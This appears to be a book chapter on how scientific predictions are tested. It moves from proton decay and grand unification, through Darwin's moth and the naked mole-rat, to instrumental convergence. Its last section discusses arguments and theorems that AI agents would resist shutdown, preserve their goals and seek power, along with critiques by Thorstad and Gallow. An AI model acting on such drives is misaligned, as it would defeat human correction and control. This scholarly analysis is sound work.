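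Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow, both at Harvard, combined these theories in 1974. They put the three colours of the down quark in a family of five with the positron (the electron's antiparticle) and an antineutrino, under a symmetry called SU(5). The mathematics requires the charges in such a family to add up to zero, and they do:

3 × (−1/3) + 1 + 0 = 0

This explains why quarks have exactly a third or two thirds of the electron's charge, and so why atoms are neutral. The other ten particles of ordinary matter, counting each colour and each direction of spin separately, fit a family of ten. Georgi and Glashow point out in *Unified theory of elementary-particle forces* (1980) that the particles did not have to fit this way.

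If quarks and positrons belong to one family, some force must turn one into the other. The theory therefore has twelve extra force-carrying particles, usually called X particles. When two quarks in a proton exchange an X, they can become a positron and an antiquark. The antiquark joins the remaining quark to form a neutral pion, so the proton decays into a positron and a neutral pion. Georgi told Riordon, in *Unity of All Elementary-Particle Forces*, that he found this out at the end of an evening's work, thought it "rather depressing" and went to bed. Glashow was excited because an experiment could test the prediction.

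### How long a proton should last

The rate of decay depends mainly on the mass of the X particle. Physicists cannot weigh it, but they can calculate it from the strengths of the three forces. The strength of a force, α, changes with the energy E at which physicists measure it. To a good approximation,

1/α(E) = 1/α(E₀) − (b/2π) ln(E/E₀)

where b depends on which particles exist. The strong force weakens as energy rises, and the other two also change at known rates. In SU(5) all three are one force at high enough energy, so the three strengths should meet, and the energy at which they meet gives the mass of the X. The proton's lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of that mass, so an X ten times heavier makes the proton last 10,000 times longer.

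In 1974 Georgi, Helen Quinn and Steven Weinberg used this method to predict the weak mixing angle, a number that relates the strengths of the weak and electromagnetic forces. They got about 0.20 for the square of its sine, when the best measurement was 0.35. By 1980 the measured value had fallen to 0.23 ± 0.02. If every value from 0 to 1 had been equally likely, a prediction would have come within 0.03 of the measured value about one time in seventeen.

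In 1980, the predicted lifetime of the proton was about 10³¹ years, roughly a billion trillion times the age of the universe. Experimenters could test this by watching many protons. Georgi and Glashow estimated that about 50 protons and neutrons would decay each year in 1,000 tons of matter.

By 1983 the predicted lifetime of the proton had fallen to about 2 × 10²⁹ years. The prediction depends on the fourth power of a number that describes how the strength of the strong force varies with energy, and better data had cut the estimate of that number to a third of its earlier value. Physics Today's *Proton decay not seen at predicted rate* gives the predicted lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion as 4.5 × 10²⁹ years, uncertain by a factor of fifty, which is a range of about 10²⁸ to 2.3 × 10³¹ years.

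### Watching for a decay

The largest early detector, run by the Irvine-Michigan-Brookhaven (IMB) collaboration, was an 8,000-ton tank of very pure water in a salt mine near Cleveland, lined with 2,048 light sensors. A positron and a pion from a decaying proton would fly apart in nearly opposite directions, each with about half the proton's energy, and produce cones of light in the water. Neutrinos from cosmic rays caused a flash about once a day, but nearly all showed only a single track. Three events had two tracks, and the team rejected them because their directions and energies did not fit proton decay.

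After 130 days, the IMB team should have seen almost a thousand decays if the central estimate of the proton's lifetime was right, and at least eleven if the lifetime was at the top of the predicted range. It saw none. The chance of that was about 1 in 60,000 if eleven were expected. Two smaller detectors had reported possible decays, including one into a positron and a pion in the Kolar gold mine in India. If that was a real decay, IMB should have seen about ten like it.

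An experiment that detects no decays gives a lower limit on the proton's lifetime. If the lifetime were short enough that 2.3 decays were expected, the detector would still record none 10% of the time, so physicists quote that lifetime as a limit with 90% confidence. IMB's exposure was 4 × 10³² proton-years (the number of protons times the years watched). Dividing by 2.3 gives about 1.7 × 10³² years, and allowing for decays the detector would have missed lowers the limit to 1.0 × 10³² years.

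| Reported | Detector | Lower limit on the lifetime for decay to a positron and a neutral pion (years) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1983 | IMB, 80 days | 6.5 × 10³¹ |
| September 1983 | IMB, 130 days | 1.0 × 10³² |
| 1990 | IMB, all data | 5.5 × 10³² |
| 2020 | Super-Kamiokande | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |

Super-Kamiokande is a 50,000-ton tank in a Japanese mine. Its limit, published in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020), is still the best for this decay and is about a thousand times the top of the 1983 range.

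The proton might also decay in other ways. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, looked for decays that produce two pions, which some calculations suggest could be about as common as decays that produce one. They found one candidate for each type, about as many as neutrinos would produce. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) reports no sign of decays into an invisible particle and either a positron or an antimuon.

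### The desert

The 1983 prediction of proton decay came from a quantitative law and risked being refuted by observation, but nobody had independently tested one of its main background assumptions. Accelerators in 1980 could study forces at distances down to about 10⁻¹⁶ centimetres, while the three forces were supposed to become one at about 10⁻²⁹ centimetres. Minimal SU(5), the simplest version of the theory, assumed that there were no new particles across these thirteen powers of ten, a gap physicists called the desert. When Le Verrier predicted Vulcan, he also applied a law beyond the range where it had been tested, but by a far smaller margin. The omega-minus prediction needed only one more mass step, equal to the two already measured.

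The desert matters because any new particle changes b, and therefore the energy at which the forces meet. Physics Today reported in 1983 that theorists could fit SU(5) to almost any proton lifetime by adding particles to the desert. Minimal SU(5) was attractive because it did not allow such additions and so gave definite numbers. Adding particles would also have removed the theory's clean prediction of the mixing angle.

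The desert assumption later failed a test unrelated to proton decay. *Grand Unified Theories* (Nagata, Hebecker and Hisano, 2025) gives the rates at which the forces change and their modern strengths. If only the known particles exist, the equation above makes the weak and electromagnetic lines (the latter suitably adjusted) cross at about 10¹³ GeV, the electromagnetic and strong lines at about 2 × 10¹⁴ GeV, and the weak and strong lines at about 10¹⁷ GeV, so the three forces never meet at one energy. The measurements of the early 1980s were too rough to show this. The mixing-angle figure is now 0.23122 ± 0.00004, so the old prediction of 0.20 no longer counts as a success.

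Minimal SU(5) had another problem that physicists already knew about in 1983. It implied that the mass ratio of the strange quark to the down quark equals that of the muon to the electron, but the first ratio is about 20 and the second about 200.

In 1983, Georgi still thought the theory might survive. The predicted proton lifetime also depended on how often quarks come very close together inside the proton, which he said nobody really knew how to calculate. He hoped computer simulations of the strong force would lengthen the predicted lifetime by several orders of magnitude. Nagata and colleagues describe these simulations as reliable now, and the minimal theory is still excluded.

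### What survived

The failure to observe proton decay refuted the combination of SU(5), the fewest possible extra particles, and a "desert" with no new particles between the weak and unification scales. It did not refute the broader ideas that the three forces are one or that protons decay. As Duhem argued, a failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions without showing which one is wrong, and theorists had many they could change.

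The most popular change was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner. The partners alter how quickly the strengths of the forces change with energy, and the three lines then cross between about 2.0 and 2.3 × 10¹⁶ GeV. The heavier X makes proton decay into a positron and a pion much rarer. In 1983 theorists put the proton's lifetime in such theories at about 10³⁵ years, though it could have been as low as 10³⁰. If the lines meet, the strong force should have a strength of 0.117, close to the measured 0.1180 ± 0.0009. Nagata and colleagues call this agreement partly accidental, because more exact calculations with typical partner masses give about 0.126. Theorists can remove the difference by adjusting the masses of very heavy particles that nobody has observed. Searches at the Large Hadron Collider have not found the partners either.

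The simplest supersymmetric version of SU(5) also conflicts with experiment if the partners have masses around 1,000 GeV. It then predicts that the proton decays into a kaon and an antineutrino with a lifetime of less than about 10³¹ years, but searches have shown that the lifetime for this decay is at least 6.6 × 10³³ years. The predicted lifetime grows with the square of the partners' mass, so making them about 26 times heavier would remove the conflict. It is therefore hard for any one search to refute supersymmetric unification, and a later discovery of proton decay would only weakly support a version whose masses theorists had adjusted to fit the limits.

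Other surviving theories do without supersymmetry. In some theories based on a larger symmetry, SO(10), the forces merge in two stages. *Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* (2024) keeps the original particles and most of the desert, but adds small effects from physics at still higher energies, which bring the forces together and correct the mass ratios. The resulting proton lifetime is so close to the present limit that raising the limit tenfold would force theorists to put new particles in the desert. Hyper-Kamiokande, a larger detector planned in Japan, should reach about 10³⁵ years, only about four times the present limit, so this version could survive even if Hyper-Kamiokande detects no proton decay.

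## Darwin's moth and the naked mole-rat: predictions without quantitative laws

The physicists who predicted the omega-minus and proton decay had equations that gave a mass or a lifetime. Charles Darwin had none in 1862, when he wrote that Madagascar must have moths with tongues 25 to 28 centimetres long. He reasoned from function. An orchid there could reproduce only if an insect with a tongue that long pollinated it, so he inferred that such an insect existed. Two zoologists described such a moth in 1903. In the 1970s the American zoologist Richard Alexander used similar reasoning to work out where a mammal might live in colonies with a queen and workers, as ants do, and the naked mole-rat proved to be such a mammal.

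### The flower and the rod

In January 1862 Darwin received flowers of *Angraecum sesquipedale*, a white, star-shaped orchid that grows only in Madagascar. A hollow tube called a spur hangs from each flower and holds nectar at its closed end. Darwin wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker, "Good Heavens what insect can suck it" (Beccaloni 2017, *Wallace's Moth and Darwin's Orchid*).

In *Orchids* (1862), Darwin reported that the spurs were 11.5 inches (29 cm) long and that only the lowest 1.5 inches (4 cm) held nectar. An insect at the entrance would need a tongue about 10 inches (25 cm) long to reach any of it. Darwin concluded that Madagascar must have moths with tongues that extend to between 10 and 11 inches.

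Darwin also wanted to know how the flower passed on its pollen. Orchids pack their pollen into small masses with sticky pads, which glue themselves to a visiting insect that carries the pollen to another flower. Darwin pushed bristles and needles into the spur, but no pollen came out. He then thought that a large moth, straining for the last drop of nectar, would force the thick base of its tongue into a cleft above the entrance. He imitated this with a rod a tenth of an inch thick. As he pulled it back, the edges of the cleft gripped it, the pads stuck to it and the pollen came away. This worked every time. Twice he also managed to leave the pollen on the part of the flower that receives it.

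The experiment suggested why the spur was so long. A moth whose tongue was longer than the spur could drink without pushing the base into the cleft, and would leave without any pollen. Darwin's inference had four steps:

1. The orchid flourishes in Madagascar, so something must be pollinating it.
2. Orchids of its tribe depend on insects. Darwin had examined 24 genera and concluded that none would set seed without them.
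3. The pollen comes away only when something thick pushes through the cleft, and an insect would push that far only to reach the nectar.
4. The nectar begins 25 cm down, so the insect's tongue must be about that long. Moths were the likeliest candidates, since some English hawkmoths (large, fast moths that hover at flowers) have tongues as long as their bodies.

Darwin had tested much of the background on English orchids, so this evidence did not depend on the existence of a moth in Madagascar. On one spike of the pyramidal orchid, 48 of the 49 lower flowers had produced seed capsules. Insects had taken pollen from only 57 of 223 flowers of this species on a windy bank above the sea, but from 102 of 168 in two sheltered valleys half a mile away. Darwin also found moths with its pollen stuck to their tongues. He then cut six spurs to about half their length, and insects removed pollen from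 three of these flowers and from 13 of 15 uncut ones. That test was weak, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in nine, and Darwin admitted that he should have used more flowers.

### Wallace and the Duke of Argyll

Darwin suggested that the spur and the tongue had lengthened together in a race. The Duke of Argyll objected in *The Reign of Law* (1867), arguing that such ingenious structures showed the direct work of a creator. He added that Darwin claimed only to "partially understand" how the spur had arisen. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, replied the same year.

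In *Creation by Law*, Wallace asked readers to imagine a time when the spur was about six inches long and the moths that visited it had tongues of similar length. Some flowers would have slightly shorter spurs. Moths could empty these without pushing to the base, so the flowers would go unpollinated. Flowers with longer spurs would leave more offspring, and the average length would grow, just as if a gardener sowed seed only from the flowers with the longest spurs. Smaller moths would eventually stop visiting the flower, and larger species would replace them. Among these, the moths with the longest tongues would get the most nectar and leave the most descendants.

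Wallace called this outcome inevitable, but he also listed conditions that could have stopped it, such as a predator that thinned out the longest-tongued moths. His theory therefore did not determine how long the spur should be. He used it to explain a spur length that was already known, and to predict the moth.

Alfred Russel Wallace made the prediction more specific than Darwin's by measuring hawkmoths in the British Museum. One from South America had a tongue 9.25 inches (23.5 cm) long, and one from tropical Africa, now called *Xanthopan morganii*, had a tongue of 7.5 inches (19 cm). A tongue two or three inches longer, he wrote, could reach the nectar in the largest flowers. He told naturalists to look for the moth in Madagascar "with as much confidence as astronomers searched for the planet Neptune".

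Finding the moth could not settle his argument with the Duke. In Wallace's summary of the Duke's view, the creator had lengthened the moth's tongue in proportion to the spur and had built the flower so that only this moth could keep it from dying out. The moth should therefore exist on either account, so its discovery has a Bayes factor of about 1 between them. Darwin praised the summary in a letter published by the Darwin Correspondence Project, telling Wallace how "capitally" he had turned the tables. The prediction tested a claim both sides accepted, that the flower needed an insect with a very long tongue.

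### The moth arrives, a little short

In the second edition of *Orchids*, Darwin recalled that some entomologists had ridiculed the prediction. By then he could answer them with an 1873 report of a Brazilian hawkmoth whose dried tongue was between 10 and 11 inches long. The report showed that an insect could have such a tongue, but left open whether one lived in Madagascar.

In 1903 Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described a Madagascan form of Wallace's African hawkmoth, with a 22.5 cm tongue. They named it *praedicta*, "predicted". According to Beccaloni, the name referred to Wallace's prediction, and they did not mention Darwin's.

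The prediction was right about the kind of animal and the place, but less accurate about tongue length. *A new taxonomic status for Darwin's "predicted" pollinator* (Minet, Basquin and colleagues, 2021) reports the tongue lengths of 77 of these moths. The average was 20.8 cm, nearly 5 cm below Darwin's range, and the longest was 28.5 cm, the longest known in any insect. The orchid's spurs range from 27 to 43 cm. Darwin had worked from a few cultivated plants, and he noted that wild ones might hold more nectar, so shorter tongues could reach it.

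The evolutionary race would also produce a spur somewhat longer than the tongue. *Armament Imbalances* explains that natural selection should favour spurs longer than the moths' tongues until the moths can no longer reach the nectar.

Arditti, Elliott and colleagues (2012) point out in *'Good Heavens what insect can suck it'* that for more than a century biologists assumed this moth pollinated the orchid, although nobody had seen it visit the flower. In 1992 researchers found one of the orchid's sticky pads on a moth. Lutz Wasserthal then watched captive moths visit the flowers, and in 2004 Philip DeVries filmed a visit in the wild. Biologists had confirmed that the moth existed 41 years after Darwin's prediction, but it took them 130 years to confirm that it pollinated the orchid.

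The later evidence, pollen from this orchid on the moth, was much stronger than the moth's existence. There are over 1,450 species of hawkmoth, according to *Fuelling on the wing*, and few have tongues averaging more than 20 cm. If there are five such species in the world, and about sixty hawkmoth species live in Madagascar, there is about a one-in-five chance that the island would have at least one of the five even if long tongues had nothing to do with the orchid. On these assumed figures, the moth's existence has a Bayes factor of only about 5 in favour of Darwin's account. The pollen would be far more surprising if he was wrong.

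Darwin's moth may not be the orchid's only pollinator. Minet and colleagues could not rule out another Madagascan hawkmoth, *Coelonia solani*, which has a tongue averaging 17.6 cm and pollinates the orchid's closest relative. A third species with a shorter tongue visited the flowers in a large flight tent but took no pollen, as Darwin had expected of small moths.

Minet and colleagues also concluded that *praedicta* is a separate species, not a local form of the African moth. The Natural History Museum's *Moth predicted to exist by Darwin and Wallace becomes a new species* reports 25 physical differences between the two, and a DNA difference larger than the museum would expect even between species. Wallace had therefore used a close relative as a guide to the moth he predicted.

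### Why the spur is so long

Biologists still disagree about Darwin's explanation of the spur. *Resource Competition Triggers the Co-Evolution of Long Tongues and Deep Corolla Tubes* describes the main alternative, proposed by Wasserthal. In his view, the orchid adapted to a series of pollinators, each with a longer tongue than the last, instead of evolving in a race with one moth. The moths' tongues may have lengthened for other reasons.

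Experiments support part of Darwin's account. When L. A. Nilsson shortened the spurs of two European orchid species, the plants reproduced less successfully, and other researchers found the same in two more plant species. But Wasserthal's explanation also requires that longer spurs help the flower. The two accounts disagree about whether flowers caused the moths' tongues to become longer.

Haverkamp, Bing and colleagues (2016), in *Innate olfactory preferences for flowers matching proboscis length ensure optimal energy gain*, tested whether moths benefit from feeding on flowers that match their tongues, using an American hawkmoth and several kinds of tobacco flower. The moths were born preferring the scent of flowers that matched the length of their tongues, and only those flowers gave them enough energy to make up for hovering. The researchers took this as support for Darwin. The result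 shows that a good match benefits the moth today, but not how the match arose. The Madagascan moth also drinks from baobabs, lilies and other plants, so Darwin's orchid may have had little influence on how its tongue evolved.

Darwin's prediction did not depend on whether the long flower or the long tongue came first, because a flower that needs a very long tongue implies an insect that has one.

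### Inferences that failed

A few pages after the moth, Darwin made a similar inference about another orchid, *Acropera*, and got it wrong. The opening for pollen was so narrow that he could hardly force any in. The surface that receives the pollen was barely sticky, and the ovules, which should become seeds, looked undeveloped in all six ovaries he examined. He wrote that he saw no reason to doubt that his plant was male, and inferred that a female form must exist, perhaps under another name.

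John Scott, of the Botanic Gardens in Edinburgh, wrote to Darwin on 11 November 1862 that he had pollinated six *Acropera* flowers and that two had begun to form fruit. He later sent Darwin capsules of good seed. Darwin admitted a "great error" in *Notes on the Fertilization of Orchids* (1869), explaining that he had not known that in many orchids the ovules develop only weeks or months after pollination. He had compared *Acropera* with many other orchids but had not waited to see what became of its ovaries.

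In the same book, Darwin correctly inferred that the orchid *Catasetum* has separate sexes. In this case he had both male and female forms to compare, and Hermann Crüger, director of the botanic gardens in Trinidad, confirmed the result by pollinating the female flowers with pollen from the males.

Darwin was also wrong about nectar. Christian Konrad Sprengel, an eighteenth-century German botanist, had found no nectar in several common orchids and concluded that they deceived insects. Darwin examined one species on 23 consecutive days, including at midnight, and found its spurs dry. He still could not believe in "so gigantic an imposture", because he thought moths too sensible to keep visiting empty flowers. He proposed instead that they pierced the lining of the spur and drank the fluid inside its wall. By 1869 he had seen tiny specks that looked like punctures and thought the idea could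 be "safely accepted". Botanists have since agreed with Sprengel that these orchids deceive insects.

In 1991 the entomologist Gene Kritsky made a prediction closely modelled on Darwin's. Another Madagascan orchid, *Angraecum longicalcar*, has a spur of nearly 40 cm, so Kritsky expected the island to have a moth with a longer tongue than *praedicta*. Nobody has found one. Minet and colleagues reject the idea, partly because the spurs of Darwin's own orchid can reach 43 cm. Botanists from Kew set camera traps at the only known wild population of *longicalcar* and recorded no pollinator. Beccaloni suggests that the flower may trick *praedicta* by resembling Darwin's orchid, or that its moth is extinct and the plant now pollinates itself. He also notes that naturalists know the island's larger moths fairly well.

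Kritsky had less reason for confidence than Darwin. By 1991 people presumed that a moth with a tongue of about 22 cm pollinated a flower with a 30 cm spur, so spur length was a poor guide to tongue length. Darwin had also used a rod to test what would remove the pollen, and his orchid was plentiful, so something was clearly pollinating it. Kritsky's orchid is critically endangered and may no longer have an effective pollinator.

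### Alexander's imaginary mammal

In ants, honeybees and termites, one or a few members of a colony produce all the offspring while the others work. Biologists call this eusociality. In 1964 William Hamilton pointed out that the genetics of ants, bees and wasps make full sisters more closely related to each other than to their own offspring, so a worker may pass on more of her genes by raising sisters. Mammals and termites do not have this genetic system.

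Alexander gave more weight to how animals live. Gadagkar (2021), in *More Fun Than Fun*, summarises Alexander's 1974 argument that eusociality evolves more easily where parents and offspring live close together in protected nests, because the parents can then turn their offspring into sterile helpers. Critics replied that birds and mammals are devoted parents, so some should be eusocial too, but nobody knew of any that were.

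Alexander asked what such an animal would have to be like. Braude (1997) lists twelve features in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality*. The first four were based on primitive termites, which nest inside the logs they eat.

| Feature | Alexander's reason |
|---|---|
| 1. A safe nest | a colony is a rich meal for predators |
| 2. A nest that can grow | workers can then make it more valuable |
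| 3. Plenty of food in or near it | large groups need not compete |
| 4. Food that is safe to collect | members need not compete over who takes the risk |
| 5. Life entirely underground | few logs or trees could hold a large colony |
| 6. A mammal | suggested by life underground |
| 7. A rodent | many rodents nest underground |
| 8. A diet of large roots and tubers | small roots and grubs are too scattered and suit lone feeders |
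| 9. A main predator, such as a snake, that can enter the burrow but that one or a few defenders can stop | workers and breeders can then evolve different life spans |
| 10. Tropics with wet and dry seasons | plants there store water and food in large roots |
| 11. Hard clay soil | digging predators cannot break in |
| 12. The open woodland or scrub of Africa | suggested by the climate and soil |

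He described this animal in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At Northern Arizona University, the mammal expert Terry Vaughan called it a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent of East Africa, and referred him to Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied the animal's ecology and physiology. Jarvis's 1981 paper and later work showed that the species was eusocial. Faulkes says in *The curious biology of the naked mole-rat* that a colony can contain up to 300 animals, with only one breeding female.

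Specialists already knew of the animal, and they knew enough about its way of life for Vaughan to recognise it at once. Braude says they knew nothing about its social system, so the queen was the part of the prediction that no one had observed. The twelve matches are also not independent successes, because Alexander inferred some of them from others. He inferred that the animal would be a rodent because it lived underground, and that it would live in African scrub because of the climate and soil.

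Still, naked mole-rats could easily have turned out to have no queen. The mole-rat family includes solitary species, according to Reed College, so living underground in Africa did not guarantee a colony. Anyone who thought that eusociality required the unusual genetics of ants and bees had no reason to expect it in a rodent. The discovery therefore supports Alexander's emphasis on the nest and food supply, and it is consistent with the broader idea that animals help their relatives, since colony members are related.

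The mole-rat case is weaker than Darwin's in two ways. First, Darwin published his prediction before anyone caught the moth, while Braude's list appeared two decades after the lectures, in an article written to show that evolutionary theory makes predictions. Second, Alexander's theory did not require any eusocial mammal to exist. If Vaughan had not recognised the description, Alexander could reasonably have said that mammals had not yet evolved this way of life.

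Not all twelve features were necessary, either. Biologists later identified a second eusocial mammal, the Damaraland mole-rat, which digs in sand in southern Africa rather than hard clay.

### What an argument from function needs

A functional argument with more steps can go wrong in more places. If each of Darwin's four steps was 95% likely to be right, independently of the others, the probability that all four were right was about 81%. For ten independent steps that are each 80% likely, it is only about 11%. The items on Alexander's long list did not all have to be right, so Vaughan could have recognised the animal even if Alexander had been wrong about the soil.

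The step that fails most often in these examples is the claim that only one thing could meet the need. Darwin did not think of late-developing ovules for *Acropera*, and he rejected deception, which Sprengel had proposed. Without an equation, no calculation can show that an option is missing, so someone has to look for other options and test them. Darwin could do this with the Madagascan flower because he had specimens. He found that needles failed and the rod worked, and he already knew that one British species, the bee orchid, pollinates itself.

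The same method also corrected one of Darwin's mistakes. He had supposed that insects pollinate lady's slipper orchids by pushing their tongues in through a small side opening. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino objected that this would pollinate the flower with its own pollen, which orchids generally avoid, so insects must do something else. The American botanist Asa Gray had already suggested that small insects enter at the top and crawl out at the side. Each time Darwin put a small bee into a flower, it came out through the side opening smeared with pollen. Hermann Müller then found wild bees of the same genus doing this.

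Darwin also knew that something was already pollinating his orchid, because the orchid was thriving, so he only had to work out what it was. Alexander had to argue that conditions favouring eusociality would have produced it, although natural selection often fails to produce arrangements that would be useful. Instrumental convergence is also an argument from usefulness, and such an argument can be wrong about what exists even when it correctly identifies what would be useful.

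Finally, the prediction has to be as specific as Meehl asked. Darwin named a kind of insect, an island and a tongue length that some entomologists thought absurd. As with Mendeleev's elements, though, one failed search could not have refuted his prediction. A functional prediction is easier to test when the animal is already known, as the naked mole-rat was, because researchers can dig up a colony and count the breeding females.

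## Instrumental convergence: what the argument and the theorems predict

Instrumental convergence is an argument from usefulness, like Alexander's argument about colonial mammals, but it concerns AI systems whose final goals nobody knows. In an early version, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous unless it was designed with special care. Without that care, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for other people's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things, but each would help it win at chess. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless they were explicitly counteracted.

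The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the version that most later writers discuss. In 2012 he argued that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, and argued that even a machine whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. People might be both a threat and a source of useful atoms. In 2014 he concluded that the "default outcome" of creating a machine far more intelligent than people was an existential catastrophe.

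### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Certain means would help an agent achieve most goals.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue those means.
- They will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, using the word "implying" in his definition. Thorstad thinks this step needs an argument, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if escape were guaranteed, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The third claim needs still more support, since most people pursue some money and influence but very few try to rule the world.

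Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* about the drawbacks of pursuing something useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take a great deal of time and probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on the drawbacks, the risk and the alternatives as well as the benefits. Some people reply that a superintelligent machine could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires, which the orthogonality thesis rules out. That answer goes slightly too far, because the chance of failure is also a drawback, and a more capable agent fails less often whatever it wants.

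### Most goals favour staying on

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a value. They asked which moves are best for most reward functions.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between two paths. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a room with *n* end states, where the agent can choose any one and stay there. Each of the *n* + 1 end states, including shutdown, has a value drawn independently and at random from the same range, and the agent goes to the one with the highest value. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and the agent avoids it with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That probability is 75% with three end states in the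 room and 99% with 99.

The theorem does not need random draws. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values to shutdown and the three states in the room. Shutdown gets the highest value in only 6 of them, and a state in the room gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If the futures open to the agent after one move include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the agent has no other way to reach either set, then at least as many reassignments of the values make the first move best as make the second best. Permanent shutdown is a single unchanging future, so the futures open after a move that preserves several options usually include a copy of it.

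*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the value of the best future it could choose from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If the values of end states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and a room with three end states has a power of 3/4. A move that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. An appendix gives a case in which a move leading to a power of 3/4 is no more likely to be optimal than one leading to a power of 2/3.

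The proofs cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The researchers also suggest that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture. Thorstad points out that this conjecture matters most for the third claim, since an agent can keep its options open without disempowering anyone.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to agents that are not perfect optimizers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The extended result requires only that changing a setting could redirect the agent's choices toward different outcomes, as one can set a thermostat to a different temperature. Any procedure that chooses actions based only on their expected utility (the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) qualifies. The result is still a count of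 possible targets.

In a 2022 thesis, Turner used the count of goals to make a forecast. He suggested that because most possible goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Thorstad raises two objections to this step.

### Dreamland

In the example, the agent usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is one state and the room has *n*. Suppose an engineer replaces shutdown with *n* separate states where the agent does something harmless and can never leave. If their values are also independent random draws, the best state is as likely to be among these as in the room, so the agent avoids the harmless states only half the time. With 30 harmless states and three in the room, it enters a harmless state about 91% of the time.

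Thorstad calls such a region Dreamland and imagines that its states differ only in internal processes such as counting sheep. The theorem implies that for most reward functions, entering a large enough Dreamland is at least as good as entering the room. A defender who accepts this must also accept that engineers could easily avoid the danger by offering their agents a Dreamland. A defender who rejects it will probably say that a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states alike because they are nearly the same. That is plausible, and if the agent values them exactly alike, the chance of avoiding them returns to *n*/(*n* + 1). But then the answer depends on which differences the agent cares about, which we cannot learn by counting states.

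The defender can still say that the outside world contains many more differences worth caring about than a sheep-counting program does. This seems right for most goals people are likely to give a machine, but it is an assumption about those goals, so it has to be added to the theorem as an extra premise.

### Counting possible goals and predicting an actual agent

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on those it would have if they were rearranged. A person might be able to help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and might value these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, 18 give a crime the highest value. Nobody concludes that this person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because genes and upbringing do not assign values by random shuffling.

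Training does not choose an agent's values at random. A count of reward functions gives a probability only if the process that produces the agent is about equally likely to produce each of them. Turner and colleagues do not model training, so their theorem cannot show that this condition holds.

Training can give a system the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But Thorstad argues that this system was very simple, and that a language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right choice in an imaginary case without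 making it when it acts. Researchers have since tested models in situations where they can act.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly answered the objection in 2023. Clark (2026) describes their result in *The Veto Variable*, a defence of one version of instrumental convergence. They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, a more relevant set than all possible goals, and argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The argument still assumes that training gives the agent one of these goals, and that none of them is much likelier than the others.

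### Gallow's random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires, and asks what she would do. Sia values each way the world could turn out to some degree. We expect no outcome to have a higher value than any other, values above and below the average are equally likely, and the values of different outcomes are independent. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

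Gallow proves that an agent with random desires, facing a single choice between two acts, is equally likely to prefer either, however the choice is described. With three or more acts, a bias appears towards those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while the value of a sure outcome can be very high or very low. If the values follow a bell curve, the spread for an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for a sure outcome, about 0.71 for two equally likely outcomes and 0.5 for four. The act with the widest spread ranks first most often and also last most often. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of ranking first are 38%, 33% and 29%.

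Two more biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose from the other prizes tomorrow. If there are 100 prizes in all, today's is the best only one time in a hundred, so she will probably wait. This is the *n*/(*n* + 1) calculation again, and it gives a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Sia also tends to keep her desires. If she keeps them, she can later choose whichever of two outcomes she prefers, and if she changes them, her new desires will determine the choice. If the two outcomes of keeping her desires and the one result of changing them have independent values drawn from the same range, keeping them is best two times in three.

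Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Having more choices later can even make Sia more likely to choose a dangerous option. Suppose a safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette gives her the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so, other things being equal, she is more likely to play. The usual means can also get in the way of a goal. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay her.

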